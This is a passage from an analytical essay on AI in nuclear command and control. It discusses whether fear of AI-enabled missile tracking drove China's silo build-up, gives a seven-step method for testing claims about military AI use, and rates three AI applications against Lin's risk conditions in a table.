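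Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment doubts more broadly that better American weapons are the main reason for China's build-up. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) quotes his argument that if they were, China "had every reason to say so directly" and put pressure on Washington. Zhao (2024) separates technical motives for the build-up from political ones, and reports that Chinese officials want to stabilise the political relationship before they discuss nuclear issues. But China's silence may have another explanation, since a government may not want to admit that an enemy can find its missiles. China also denied that it had silo fields that commercial satellites had photographed, so its official statements are a poor guide to its motives.

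The silos have several possible explanations. A government might build hundreds of fixed silos and plan to fire their missiles on warning of an attack because it no longer trusted its mobile launchers to stay hidden, because it feared American missile defences, or because it wanted the status of a larger nuclear power. Some Chinese specialists do fear AI-enabled tracking, but the evidence does not show that this fear influenced Xi Jinping or that he would have built fewer silos without it.

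The argument from belief therefore needs its own evidence about what leaders think and how those beliefs changed their decisions. Without that evidence, it could justify alarm about any weapon, however useless. If the argument is correct, exaggeration is itself dangerous. An American analyst who overstates how well AI can find Chinese launchers may help convince Beijing that it needs more launchers. Admitting that the technology works poorly might calm an adversary, but the adversary would have little reason to believe the admission.

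### How to test a new claim

A statement by the think-tank president Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, makes a good exercise. He calls it "true but misleading" that the five largest nuclear powers deny having AI in their launch systems, because they "use AI for threat detection and target selection". A reader could test this claim, or the next one like it, in the following way:

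1. Replace the general words with particular ones. Which program does "AI" mean, which state uses it, and for what? Waslekar's sentence covers five states and two tasks, so it needs ten pieces of evidence.
2. Look at the verb. "Use" requires a system in service, while "could use" requires only an idea. If the author cites a source, check that it has the same verb.
3. Follow the citations back to someone who saw the system, its budget or its test results. Ten articles that rely on one report count as one piece of evidence.
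4. Ask how the author could know, and who gains if people believe it.
5. Compare the software with what it would replace. Human officers and a 46-cent chip have caused false alarms too, so an AI's error rate means little alone.
6. Ask what would count against the claim. If its supporters treat silence as proof of secrecy and disclosure as proof of danger, nothing could.
7. See whether the recommendation depends on the claim. More time for decisions would be worth having even if Waslekar were wrong.

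Waslekar's claim is partly correct, since armed forces do use AI to analyse intelligence and select conventional targets. But the public evidence that they use it for nuclear warning and targeting consists of hints, such as industry reports about Chinese radars, and does not cover all five states.

If a use is real, the next step is to judge how dangerous it is. Lin lists six conditions that make an application less risky, and the more of them it meets, the stronger the case for it. He gives maintenance as an example of a low-stakes use. The other ratings here are rough judgements based on his conditions.

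| Condition | Predicting faults in a radio | Merging satellite and radar warnings | Recommending a response to a president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to check the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Minutes at most |
| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes | For missile launches, but not for nuclear attacks | No |
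| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if officers still see the separate readings | Only if advisers can still brief the president unaided |
| Something can limit the damage | Yes, a spare radio | Only until missiles leave | Only until missiles leave |

Several of the bad ratings come from the plan for using the weapons rather than from the software. They would improve, even with the same software, if a president could wait a day before responding.
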